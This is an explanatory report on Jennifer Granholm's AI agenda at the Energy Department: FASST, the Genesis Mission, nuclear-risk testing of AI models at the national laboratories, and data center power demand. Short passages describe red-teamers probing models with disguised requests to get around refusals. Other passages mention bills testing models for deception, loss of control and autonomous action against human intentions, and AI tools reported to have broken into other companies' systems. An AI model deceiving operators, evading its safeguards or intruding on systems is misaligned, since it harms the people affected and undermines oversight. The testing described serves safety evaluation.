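# Jennifer Granholm on the Energy Department's AI agenda, FASST and AI power demand

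## Jennifer Granholm and the Energy Department's role in AI

Jennifer Granholm is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who served as US Secretary of Energy from February 25, 2021 to January 20, 2025. She ran the Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for energy policy, the country's nuclear weapons and much of its physical science. Artificial intelligence became one of the department's main concerns in the second half of her term for two reasons. DOE wanted to build and test AI on its very powerful computers, and the private data centers that train and run AI needed more and more electricity after years in which American demand had barely grown.

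### From Michigan to Washington

Granholm was born in Vancouver in 1959, grew up in California and studied law at Harvard. She said in CleanCapital's *Experts Only Podcast Episode #135*, after leaving office, that she was the first in her family to graduate from college and had expected to practice civil rights law. She moved to Michigan, her husband's home state, and worked as a prosecutor and county lawyer before voters elected her attorney general (1999–2003) and then governor for two terms (2003–2011).

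Granholm came to energy policy through the car industry. Michigan lost factories to low-wage countries throughout her time as governor, and in 2009 General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt. The federal rescue pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles, and Granholm traveled to Japan and Germany to recruit makers of battery parts. Some of the gains did not last. Greenville, a town of about 8,000, lost a refrigerator factory, gained a solar panel factory and then lost that too. Granholm told CleanCapital she had concluded that a state cannot compete with China, and that without a federal strategy Americans were "bringing a knife to the fight".

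After her second term she taught at Berkeley and ran a project there on clean energy jobs. She already knew Joe Biden well, having played Sarah Palin in his practice debates in 2008. He had manufacturing in mind as much as energy when he offered her the department, and the Senate confirmed her 64 to 35.

Since January 2025 she has worked as an adviser, including at DGA Group, an advisory and lobbying firm. In November 2025 New Jersey's governor-elect, Mikie Sherrill, made her co-chair of a committee on the state's energy costs. Her speakers' bureau, Keppler Speakers, also lists her in *Secretary Jennifer Granholm* as chief executive of Granholm Energy and a board member of Edison International, which owns one of California's largest utilities. She therefore has a commercial interest in the power industry, which is relevant to her views on who should build new infrastructure.

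Data centers have become her main subject. On a Michigan radio program, WEMU's *1st Friday Focus on the Environment* (2026), she argued that they can help the grid if their owners bring their own power, pay for the connection and cut their use when supply is tight. She cited a Google project in Van Buren Township as a good example and, as a cautionary one, an Oracle site in Saline Township, which she said had taught the industry to be open with residents. By August she was blunter, saying in an interview included in the U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *ICYMI* (2026) that if she were running for office she would refuse any data center that did not meet a fixed list of conditions, including a fee for leaving early and a community benefits agreement.

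### Why an energy department has an AI policy

Much of DOE's budget goes to work other than energy policy. In *Testimony of Secretary Jennifer M. Granholm* (2024), Granholm defended a $51 billion budget request for fiscal year 2025 before Senate appropriators. Of that, $25 billion would go to DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains nuclear weapons and tries to stop their spread, and $8.6 billion to the Office of Science, which funds basic research. Together, they make up roughly two thirds of the request.

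Most of the technical work happens at 17 national laboratories, research centers such as Oak Ridge, Argonne and Los Alamos. Their range is very wide. In December 2024, in her *Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm Farewell Remarks* (2025) to the laboratories, she credited them with the X-ray work behind a leading AIDS drug, a breakthrough in laser fusion and the power system of a NASA rover on Mars. (She did not mention AI, although by then it had taken up a good deal of her year.)

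The department's supercomputers grew largely out of its nuclear weapons work. The United States stopped exploding nuclear devices in 1992, and the laboratories turned to computer simulation to check that aging warheads would still function. Granholm's 2025 budget request included $880 million for the NNSA's simulation and computing, which supports "exascale" machines that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Scientists can use the same kind of machine to train AI models.

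The laboratories' second asset is data. They hold decades of measurements from particle colliders, X-ray sources and weapons research, some of them classified, which a private AI company cannot simply collect from the internet. In one early use of AI at the laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with Microsoft to search for battery materials. According to GovCIO's *Energy Exploring AI in Clean Energy, Supercomputing*, Granholm said the search began with 32 million possibilities. AI is well suited to such searches because a model can discard poor candidates far faster than chemists can make and test them.

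DOE also has the expertise of the NNSA's staff. A person testing whether a chatbot can help build a nuclear weapon has to recognize a correct answer, and the correct answers are secret. Few people outside the weapons laboratories could do this, which is why testing AI models became part of DOE's agenda alongside science.

Members of Congress were arguing much of this case before the White House acted. At a hearing in September 2023, Senator Maria Cantwell called the laboratories essential to American leadership in AI and asked witnesses how the laboratories' supercomputers might help assess the risks of AI systems (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2023). Cantwell represents Washington State, home of the Pacific Northwest laboratory, so she was also speaking up for a local employer, but the point about computers and data is still valid.

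### What a secretary can and cannot do

A Secretary of Energy can direct the department's laboratories to work on a subject, though mostly indirectly, since contractors run all but one of them under agreements with the department. She can publish analysis and lend to energy projects within limits that Congress sets. She can also bring people together for meetings, as Granholm often did.

On February 23, 2024, Granholm and Cantwell met laboratory leaders and technology companies in Seattle. GeekWire's *Can AI boost clean energy efforts* named Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmakers Intel and Micron, and the AI companies Scale AI and SambaNova as participants, and described some bargaining over what each could offer. Much of the discussion was about making AI use less electricity, for instance through better materials for chips. Afterward, in *Sec. Granholm AI Press Conference Remarks* (2024), Cantwell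 predicted that Granholm would soon come to the Capitol with a list of things that needed funding.

An energy secretary can propose a new program, but it normally needs two separate acts of Congress: an authorization, which permits it and may cap its spending, and an appropriation, which provides the money. Granholm's 2025 budget request included $455 million for AI, but the request itself provided no money. Her largest AI proposal, a program for the laboratories called FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), needed both acts at the scale she wanted. A bill to authorize it, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, went before the U.S. Senate in 2024.

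Granholm had even less control over electricity. Utilities and private developers build most power plants, and state commissions set the rates that households pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees power lines between states, is formally part of DOE but does not take orders from the secretary. Control over land use is even more local. Granholm's interviewer at WEMU pointed out that townships and cities make the big decisions about data centers in Michigan. Granholm agreed that the levels of government have to coordinate, and by August 2026 she was suggesting a federal minimum standard that states could raise.

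### The October 2023 order and the new office

President Biden signed his executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on October 30, 2023. It gave work to more than 20 agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of slides for one of the department's advisory committees. DOE's main tasks were these:

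| Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Assess the risks of using AI in the energy system, and repeat the exercise every year | 90 days (January 28, 2024) |
| Start a pilot program with the goal of training 500 new AI researchers by 2025 | 120 days (February 27, 2024) |
| Help the National Science Foundation set up a research network on privacy | 120 days (February 27, 2024) |
| Report on what AI could do for the electric grid; develop tools for building scientific AI models; open an office to coordinate the department's AI work | 180 days (April 27, 2024) |
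| Plan tools and test sites for checking whether AI models can assist with nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats | 270 days (July 26, 2024) |

A president can use an executive order to assign work to agencies but not to fund it. Biden's lawyers therefore specified that DOE had to carry out several of the tasks, including the training program and the testing plan, with money Congress had already provided.

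By September 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy had reported a first risk assessment, a set of test sites, the privacy network and the training pilot. It did not say how many people the pilot had trained, so its list does not show whether the pilot was on course to train 500.

The coordinating office opened in December 2023, about four months early, as the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, with Helena Fu as director. It covers AI, biotechnology, quantum science and microelectronics. People in the Office of Science, the NNSA and the energy programs were already working on these, and Biden wanted one place to coordinate the work. In her May 2024 testimony, Granholm said the office would draw up a strategy, support the governance of AI and oversee the work of other offices. She asked for $5 million to run it, compared with $455 million for AI across the department. The small budget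 fit its coordinating role, since it was to work "with and through" the programs that held most of the money.

### Her view of AI

Granholm calls herself an "AI optimist". She gave her fullest statement on AI as secretary in October 2024, at a Washington conference held by NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips for AI. "We need to use AI for both offense and defense," she said, as Caulfield (2024) reported in *AI Summit*. Offense meant using AI on large problems such as climate change, cancer and national security, and defense meant keeping it away from people who would use it to do harm. She called the possibilities of AI for good "awesome, awesome". Caulfield was writing for NVIDIA's own blog and had no reason to dwell on her doubts, but the emphasis matches her other remarks. She also described data centers as something "we want to be located in the United States", which seems to reflect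 her background as a former governor of Michigan.

In March 2024 Granholm told an audience that the power demand from AI and cryptocurrency was "literally keeping me up last night". In the same appearance she said AI could speed up permits for new energy projects, according to *Granholm on AI, climate law and solar 'big-footing'* (Dabbs, 2024). She made the argument again in August 2026, suggesting that AI might "end up leapfrogging over Congress" on permitting reform. Her interviewer, Robinson Meyer of Heatmap News, raised a good objection, that the same tools let everybody file more and longer documents, which somebody then has to review. Granholm answered only that she hoped the total time would still come down.

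In her reported remarks as secretary, Granholm named misuse and strain on the power supply as the dangers of AI. After leaving office, she also discussed job losses. In April 2026, Michael Liebreich, the host of Cleaning Up's *The Era Of Fossil Fuel Unreliability Has Begun* (2026), asked her how anyone could protect office workers from losing their jobs to AI. She began with the usual reassurance that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. On whether AI would follow the same pattern, she said, "Hmm, I think not." She admitted that she had no answer and doubted that a universal basic income was one. She thought that schools should teach the technology differently and that more people might go into the trades, teaching and nursing.

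In the same conversation she said that the world would need international guardrails on harmful uses of AI, like those "we did with the nuclear industry and with nuclear weapons". The comparison carries some weight because she had overseen the American stockpile, but she made it only in passing. Nuclear controls depend heavily on tracking uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, and she did not say what inspectors would track for AI.

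In Caulfield's report of the NVIDIA conference and in her interview with Liebreich, Granholm did not raise the possibility that AI systems might escape human control, which many AI researchers regard as the gravest risk. Her department came closer to the subject in its September 2024 slides, where it argued that building very large models would teach its scientists to "predict and manage emergent behaviors", meaning behaviors that nobody designed into the system.

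### Main events, October 2023 to January 2025

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- **December 2023:** DOE opens the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies.
- **February 23, 2024:** Granholm and Cantwell meet laboratories and technology companies in Seattle.
- **May 22, 2024:** Granholm asks Senate appropriators for $455 million for AI.
- **July 2024:** Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduce the bill to authorize FASST.
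- **August 12, 2024:** Granholm says DOE is doing all it can to prepare for AI's power demand, in Axios' *Granholm confident in quenching AI's energy thirst* (2024).
- **October 2024:** She gives her "offense and defense" speech at the NVIDIA conference.
- **November 11, 2024:** DOE closes its public request for ideas on FASST.
- **January 14, 2025:** Biden signs a second order, on power and land for AI data centers.
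- **January 20, 2025:** Granholm leaves office. President Trump revokes the October 2023 order the same day.

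## FASST and the testing of AI models at the national laboratories

Deputy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked his audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", and then to imagine connecting it to the laboratories' test facilities, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who ran DOE's coordinating office for AI, wanted models that learn from scientific measurements and help with scientific problems. She did not expect the program to produce another chatbot that gives travel tips or helps with essays.

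Ten weeks later, on July 16, DOE published a roadmap. Granholm said in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that FASST would "provide a national capability in AI". The department said it aimed to build the world's most powerful "integrated scientific AI systems". It was not proposing to build more powerful general-purpose models than OpenAI or Google.

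### The four parts of the program

FASST had four parts: data, computing, models and applications. The U.S. Senate bill to authorize it, which Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced that July, describes them in the most detail.

Data came first because a model cannot learn much from decades of results in incompatible formats. DOE has 34 "user facilities", such as X-ray sources and particle accelerators, where visiting scientists run experiments. Laboratory staff would collect, clean and label the results and decide who could use them. The bill required a plan for handling both classified and open data.

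The money for computing would buy machines designed for AI, some for classified work, and pay for "testbeds" where the laboratories could try out new chips and software. DOE wanted these machines to use much less electricity, as Granholm was already calling AI's energy demand a "problem".

With data and computers in place, the laboratories would train foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The bill gave DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" models of this kind. It also required research on reliability and on alignment, which it defined as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions".

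To build the applications, scientists would train a general scientific model further for a specific job. In her May 2024 testimony, Granholm named two such jobs: looking after nuclear warheads and spotting foreign nuclear programs early. The bill would have set up at least eight research centers at the laboratories, each with one main goal and a plan to reach it within seven years.

### From battery data to a new material

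The Pacific Northwest laboratory's search for battery materials with Microsoft shows how these parts could work together. Such a search starts with what scientists have already measured or calculated, such as which arrangements of atoms are stable and how easily charged particles move through them. A model learns patterns in this data and predicts the same properties for materials that nobody has made. Researchers rule out nearly all the candidates, run slower and more exact physics calculations on the rest, and make a few of them in the laboratory. Axios reported that the researchers in this case found a battery material that uses 70% less lithium.

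FASST would have added automation to the last step. In a "self-driving" laboratory, robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the product, and software chooses what to try next. The results then go back into the training data. Failed experiments are useful too, because a model needs examples of both successes and failures, and published research contains few failures.

Axios described the battery work as a proof of concept, which seems right. A promising material still has to last through years of charging and be cheap to manufacture, and finding it faster does not show that it will do either.

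### Twelve billion dollars on paper

The 2025 budget request included $455 million for AI, within $1.9 billion for emerging technologies. The $12 billion often quoted for FASST comes from the Manchin–Murkowski bill, which would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive. That annual amount is more than five times the budget request for AI.

| Proposal or program | Amount | What happened |
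| --- | --- | --- |
| DOE's 2025 request for AI | $455 million for one year | Congress passed no regular energy budget for 2025 and mostly extended 2024 funding |
| FASST under the Senate bill | $2.4 billion a year for five years | Never authorized |
| Genesis Mission, first awards and funding offer | About $613 million in total | Mostly from DOE's existing budget |
| 2027 request for a DOE office of AI and quantum computing | $1.2 billion for one year | Left out of the House committee's bill; the Senate was still deliberating in July 2026 |

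Some people thought even $12 billion was too low. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional aide had heard similar sums from the laboratories in 2023.

Manchin, chairman of the Senate energy committee, argued that using existing laboratories would save taxpayers money. The title of his September 2024 hearing, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), strongly suggested that he wanted DOE to lead. DOE also asked the public for ideas. SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 information and software companies, called FASST "among the most significant efforts" the government had made to realize AI's potential. Its members sell data and software, so they had an obvious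 interest in the program.

The bill seems to have failed mainly for lack of time. Manchin and Murkowski introduced it four months before the 2024 election, and DOE closed its request for ideas six days after Donald Trump won. The Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill, so it would have to be reintroduced, and Manchin retired from the Senate. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a mid-2026 analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, says FASST "never got beyond the planning stage".

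### Should the government build its own models?

Fu mainly argued that FASST would take on work that companies will not or cannot pay for. A company has little commercial reason to model an aging warhead and no access to the classified data it would need. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of basic science with no foreseeable product.

DOE also argued that the government needs its own expertise to govern AI. Scientists who have trained large models can better judge what a company tells them about its own models. I expect this is true of some things, such as how a model's abilities change as it grows, though testers can learn a good deal from access to a company's model without building a rival to it. The argument is therefore stronger for funding skilled staff and enough computing for experiments than for racing to build the largest model.

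Private spending supports the same conclusion. According to IFP, companies were putting more than $100 billion into new data centers by mid-2026. A federal program of $2.4 billion a year could not have kept up for long. IFP advised DOE to think hard before training any new scientific model, because industry had led in that field. Its best example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind model of protein structures that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. But AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of proteins that began at DOE's Brookhaven laboratory, so the data part of FASST looks like the best value of the program's four parts.

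Another concern was overlap with other agencies. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate models, and ExecutiveGov reported that a group of senators wanted money for it to hire experts in red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it do harm. Two of those senators, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, have DOE laboratories in their states, so they evidently saw a role for both the institute and DOE. Kaushik also warned that if DOE trained one powerful model on classified data, an intruder who gained access to it might extract secrets from many programs at once.

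### The Genesis Mission

President Trump revived much of the plan under another name. On November 24, 2025, he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. DOE leads it under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list its pillars as infrastructure, data, models and partnerships, and the first three match FASST closely. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* quotes Gil describing the plan as "one closed-loop system" of facilities, data and computing, which the battery example would fit without changes.

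FASST's applications became a list of national challenges, 26 at first, which DOE drew largely from existing projects at the laboratories. The challenges include fusion, cheaper nuclear power, the electric grid and new materials. Granholm's emphasis on clean energy has mostly gone, as none of the 26 is devoted to wind or solar power and one covers oil and gas alongside geothermal energy. The list also contains nothing like the Senate bill's program for evaluating the dangers of AI systems, which would have covered deception of human operators and autonomous action against human intentions.

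By its first anniversary, Genesis was a working program, which FASST never became. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge. One project, under the Brookhaven laboratory, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid situations within 24 hours. A $293 million funding offer in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In October, DOE announced another $159 million for larger "phase II" projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). These figures measure activity and demand, and it is too early to expect much evidence on productivity.

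The funding is less secure than it appears from the numbers. IFP found that most of it comes from DOE's ordinary research budget. Another $265 million, for civilian and nuclear-weapons work combined, comes from the 2025 tax and spending law. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, a November 2026 interview by Zhang (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a laboratory project can keep its staff and budget while taking on the Genesis name. But with a fixed budget and no large new appropriation, money for a new priority has to come from elsewhere in the budget.

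IFP's other complaint was that Genesis lacked focus. The order compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, and IFP urged DOE to choose fewer than 26 goals. DOE has since increased the number to 33.

DOE has also become more dependent on vendors. By mid-2026, at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, had signed agreements with the department. It values the tools and computing secured from partners at $2.5 billion, about four times the $613 million in the table. Free or cheap access helps scientists, but a laboratory that builds its methods around one company's model may find it expensive to switch. The arrangement is also awkward because some of the companies that supply Genesis make the models that DOE's experts are supposed to test.

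### Why nuclear tests need cleared experts

DOE could start testing companies' models without waiting for Congress. Turk offered the department's help in September 2023, saying it could develop methods for "assessing and red-teaming AI models", according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). Biden's executive order the next month gave DOE a formal role in the work.

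At Granholm's Senate budget hearing on May 22, 2024, Heinrich, who represents New Mexico, asked how Los Alamos, Sandia and the other laboratories would take part in the new AI program. Granholm talked about their supercomputers, the plan to train 500 researchers and the power that AI uses. She then said DOE was "also concerned about the negative uses of AI" and passed the question to Jill Hruby, the head of the NNSA. Hruby said her agency was red-teaming AI models for problems that adversaries might exploit, and that it was "really well along". The exchange lasted about two minutes, and neither woman named a model the NNSA had tested or anything it had found. Forbes (2024) posted a recording of the hearing, with a transcript that gives both women the wrong names.

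Some of that silence is unavoidable, because American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret no matter who produces it. The test questions are also sensitive, since a well-chosen list would show a weapon-maker which problems matter most. People with security clearances therefore have to write the hardest tests, run them on closed computers and mark the results.

Testers generally need access to a model and some knowledge of its safeguards. They ask for dangerous help directly and then in disguised ways, and check whether the answers are correct and add anything to what a determined person could already find. A useful report covers how much the model helped, how hard it was to get around its refusals, and what the developer should fix. The developer may receive only a summary if its staff lack clearances.

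In 2024 DOE and the Commerce Department agreed to work together on AI safety research and testing. Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main point of contact and directed the NNSA to build the capacity for classified tests of nuclear and radiological risks, using automated questions and human red-teamers. The following month the institute set up a task force on national security testing that included DOE and ten of its laboratories. This arrangement was a sensible way to address the worry about overlap, at least for nuclear risks, because Commerce had no weapons scientists of its own.

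### Who acts on the results

Under voluntary testing, the developer decides what to do with a bad result. It can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a filter, built with the NNSA, that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and reported 96% accuracy in early tests. That figure measures how well the filter sorts conversations, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the underlying model's knowledge of weapons.

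Outsiders generally cannot see the questions, the scores or the level at which testers would call a model dangerous. A company could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model without revealing the results. Independent researchers also cannot repeat the nuclear tests, so a mistake by the testers could go unnoticed for a long time.

The Trump administration's newer testing system has a similar weakness. A June 2026 order set up classified assessments of how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that there was "no outside validation" and proposed that federally funded research centers with cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision.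 A similar arrangement might work for testing AI models for nuclear risks, although far fewer people outside the weapons laboratories are qualified to check those tests.

Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House finished the details of the hacking tests in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Those tests are also voluntary and do not cover nuclear risks.

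### Bills to enlarge DOE's role

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed to put AI testing at DOE into law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the more forceful bill in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to join a DOE evaluation program and to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. They could not deploy a system until they had complied, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The program would look at loss of control and threats to infrastructure, as well as effects on civil liberties and jobs. DOE's weapons scientists have no special knowledge of the last two, so the department would need to hire people with different expertise or rely on other agencies.

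The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced in July 2026, is closer to what the NNSA already does. It would create a seven-year program at the laboratories to test whether advanced models produce sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The reports would give lawmakers information they now lack, even if the details stayed classified. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio stressed that the bill is about research and "not putting guardrails on it", according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Lawmakers would decide later whether to restrict any model.

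The bill applies to the largest developers, including those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. When Eva Terry of the Deseret News asked about smaller companies, Caprio pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese firm that he said had asked American models millions of questions and learned from the answers. If dangerous knowledge spreads that way, testing the large models first makes sense. Congress cannot easily force a company in China to cooperate, but DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the laboratories could test them without its permission.

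## How much electricity AI needs, and who should pay

At her May 2024 Senate hearing, Granholm referred the question about dangerous models to Jill Hruby but spoke about electricity herself. After roughly 15 years of stable demand, utilities were hurriedly revising their plans. In January 2022, Georgia Power expected its load to grow by about 400 megawatts. By spring 2024, it expected growth of 6,600 megawatts, according to Axios' *AI advances may frustrate U.S. climate goals as electric demand surges* (2024).

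### What she said in 2024

On a tour of the Midwest in March 2024, a few weeks after her remark about losing sleep, Granholm said AI was not the problem, because it "could help to solve the problem". She also wanted her department's talks with Microsoft, Google and Amazon about their power needs "to accelerate", according to Axios' *Granholm eyes talks with Big Tech on AI power needs* (2024).

Data centers were not yet the main news when Granholm appeared at a House budget hearing on March 20. *4 takeaways from Granholm's Capitol Hill appearance* (Portuondo, 2024) highlighted cuts to nuclear and hydropower, gas exports and the dams on the Lower Snake River. Two months later, on May 22, Senator Murkowski told her that the Senate energy committee had held a hearing on rising electricity demand the day before.

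Granholm told the senators that DOE was concerned about "having enough power" for AI, but that AI could also teach people to use energy more efficiently. As an example, she said in the recording Forbes posted that NVIDIA had just halved the energy use of its chips. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because halving the energy for each calculation lowers total energy use only if customers do less than twice as many calculations, and so far they have wanted far more than that.

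In August, as DOE published an 11-page list of grants, loans and technical help for anyone building power plants, Granholm told reporters "Yes, yes we will" have enough energy for AI. She argued that the government already expected electricity demand to double by 2050 as people switched to electric cars and heating, according to Axios.

In September, Granholm said AI alone would increase electricity demand by 15% "in the next few years," as paraphrased by Axios (2024). In October, at the NVIDIA conference, she predicted "about a 15% increase in power demand on our electric grid" from data centers but did not say over what period, according to Caulfield.

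The 15% figure makes her August argument less reassuring. Doubling by 2050 requires growth of about 2.7% a year. A 15% rise over five years is 2.8% a year, so data centers alone would use up all the growth planned for that period, leaving none for electric cars and heat pumps.

### Checking the 15%

DOE published its own forecast, which Congress had requested in a 2020 law, on December 20, 2024, a month before Granholm left office. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%.

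The researchers started with the number of servers manufacturers had shipped, estimated how many were still running, and multiplied the number of each type by its average power draw. That average depends on how hard the server works and how much power it uses while idle. They then added the electricity for cooling and other building systems. For example, if an AI server draws 10 kilowatts on average and the building needs another 20% on top, the server accounts for about 105 megawatt-hours a year. A million such servers would account for about 105 terawatt-hours.

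Counting machines avoids the common error of counting the same project more than once, which happens when forecasters add up requests from developers who approach several power suppliers before choosing one. The method's weakness is that companies publish little about their equipment, so the researchers had to buy market data and rely on industry reviewers. The range for 2028 is wide because nobody knew how many AI chips would ship, how hard they would run or how operators would cool them.

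The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the forecast in June 2026 and extended it to 2030. The last column below shows each estimate as growth, calculated using total demand of about 4,000 terawatt-hours in 2023.

| Estimate | Terawatt-hours a year | Share of US electricity that year | Rise since 2023, as a share of all 2023 demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
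| Shehabi and colleagues, 2028 | 325–580 | 6.7–12% | 4–10% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2030, central case | 649 | 11.8% | 12% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2030, full range | 521–843 | 9.5–15.3% | 9–17% |
| Granholm's 15% | About 776 | Depends on the year | 15% |

Granholm's 15% therefore does not fit the period to 2028, even at the top of her own department's range. It fits 2030 only if things turn out near the high end. One of the 2026 scenarios, in which the chips that answer users' requests run harder and use more power when idle, comes to 782 terawatt-hours, almost exactly her figure. In the central case, data centers would reach it around 2031 or 2032 if they kept growing at the pace expected for 2028 to 2030. So she had the size about right for the early 2030s and was too early with "the next few years". (She may also have been thinking of data centers' share of demand, which is a different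 number and easy to confuse with growth.)

DOE's press release, *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024), mistakenly called the 325 to 580 terawatt-hours an "increase", when they are totals. The increase would be 149 to 404 terawatt-hours. Granholm said in the same release that clean energy could meet the growth. Plautz (2024) reported in *Data center energy demand could triple by 2028* that administration officials were not worried about the grid's ability to cope.

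### "No, no": the forecasts in hindsight

In an August 2026 interview, Robinson Meyer asked Granholm whether anyone had forecast the current scale of demand when she was in office. "No, no," she said, according to the transcript from the U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. She said that since December 2025 the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance had raised by 80% its forecast of the power data centers will need by 2035.

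Granholm was too hard on her own department, at least for the next couple of years. Smith and colleagues now expect use of 464 terawatt-hours in 2028, in the middle of the range that DOE published in 2024. Actual use in 2024 was 192 terawatt-hours, at the low end. Forecasters were further off in 2022. Demand is now expected to grow five times as fast between 2024 and 2029 as they predicted then, according to figures from the consultancy Grid Strategies that Bill Loveless cited on a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy.

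Granholm also doubted the new numbers, asking whether all the planned data centers would be built, whether chips would become more efficient and whether local opposition would stop some sites. The 2026 update partly supports her doubts. Since the 2024 report, market analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, although the chips are becoming more powerful and more expensive. For lack of better data, Smith and colleagues also assumed that every custom AI chip made for companies such as Google ends up in the United States, which would raise the estimate. They did not model a shortage of grid power, so their forecast shows how much electricity the expected chips would use if operators could plug them all in.

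Other forecasts vary widely. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency projected about 430 terawatt-hours for 2030. In 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute projected roughly 390 to 800 for the same year. A range that wide is little help to a utility deciding this year whether to build a plant that will run for decades.

Utilities also have to plan for more capacity than data centers use on average. Spread evenly over the year, 649 terawatt-hours is 74 gigawatts. But data centers typically use only about half the connection they ask for, because they want spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. On that basis, they would need 148 gigawatts of connections in 2030. If a utility builds for the full request and the customer uses half, somebody has to pay for the unused capacity.

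### Can AI help supply the power?

Some research supported Granholm's claim that AI was part of the remedy. The national laboratories set out possible uses in Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* (2024), published that April after a series of workshops. Kirsten Laurin-Kovitz, one of its leaders, said AI could cut the cost of designing, licensing, building and running energy infrastructure by "hundreds of billions of dollars" (Argonne National Laboratory, 2024). She gave no date for these potential savings, which depended on first solving hard problems such as combining data from many sources and formats.

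Connecting new power plants is a good test of the idea, because the delays are long and much of the work happens on computers. A developer applies to the grid operator, whose staff check that the technical details are complete and that the developer has paid a deposit and controls the land. Engineers then model the grid with the new plant added, usually for the most difficult hours of the year, to see whether any line or transformer would overload. If one would, they design an upgrade and divide the cost among the projects that need it. Some developers withdraw when they see their share, which changes the power flows, so the engineers have to run the model again.

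PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plus Washington, DC. In one recent group, 306 projects started the interconnection study process and 130 reached the third phase. According to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), the main studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or about 15 months in total.

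AI can help with both the paperwork and the modeling. In November 2024 DOE offered up to $30 million for software partnerships through its *AI for Interconnection (AI4IX)* program, partly to tell applicants promptly what was missing from their forms. Granholm called AI "an energy solution" for the backlog, Power Technology reported. PJM now uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to find the parts of application documents that need a closer look.

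There are few results so far. PJM (2026) said in April that it expected HyperQ to shorten its studies. When it accepted 715 projects for study in August, it was still planning to evaluate the tool and still expected the process to take one to two years, according to *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). But the nonprofit RMI says automation software could finish the studies in ten days, according to pv magazine USA (2026), and Senator Heinrich recounted a federal energy commissioner's example of a 600-day analysis that was done in ten days. Both claims are about the modeling, and much of that software automates ordinary engineering calculations and doesn't need the kind of AI that fills data centers.

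Faster studies would still have helped some projects a great deal. In *PJM's Queue "Progress" Is Actually a 25 GW Indictment*, GridLab, a clean energy advocacy group, found that more than a gigawatt of projects had waited five or six years to learn that they needed no grid upgrades. But studies are only one source of delay. PJM has signed agreements for another 51 gigawatts of plants. Many of them are waiting for state permits, are short of equipment, or are not being built.

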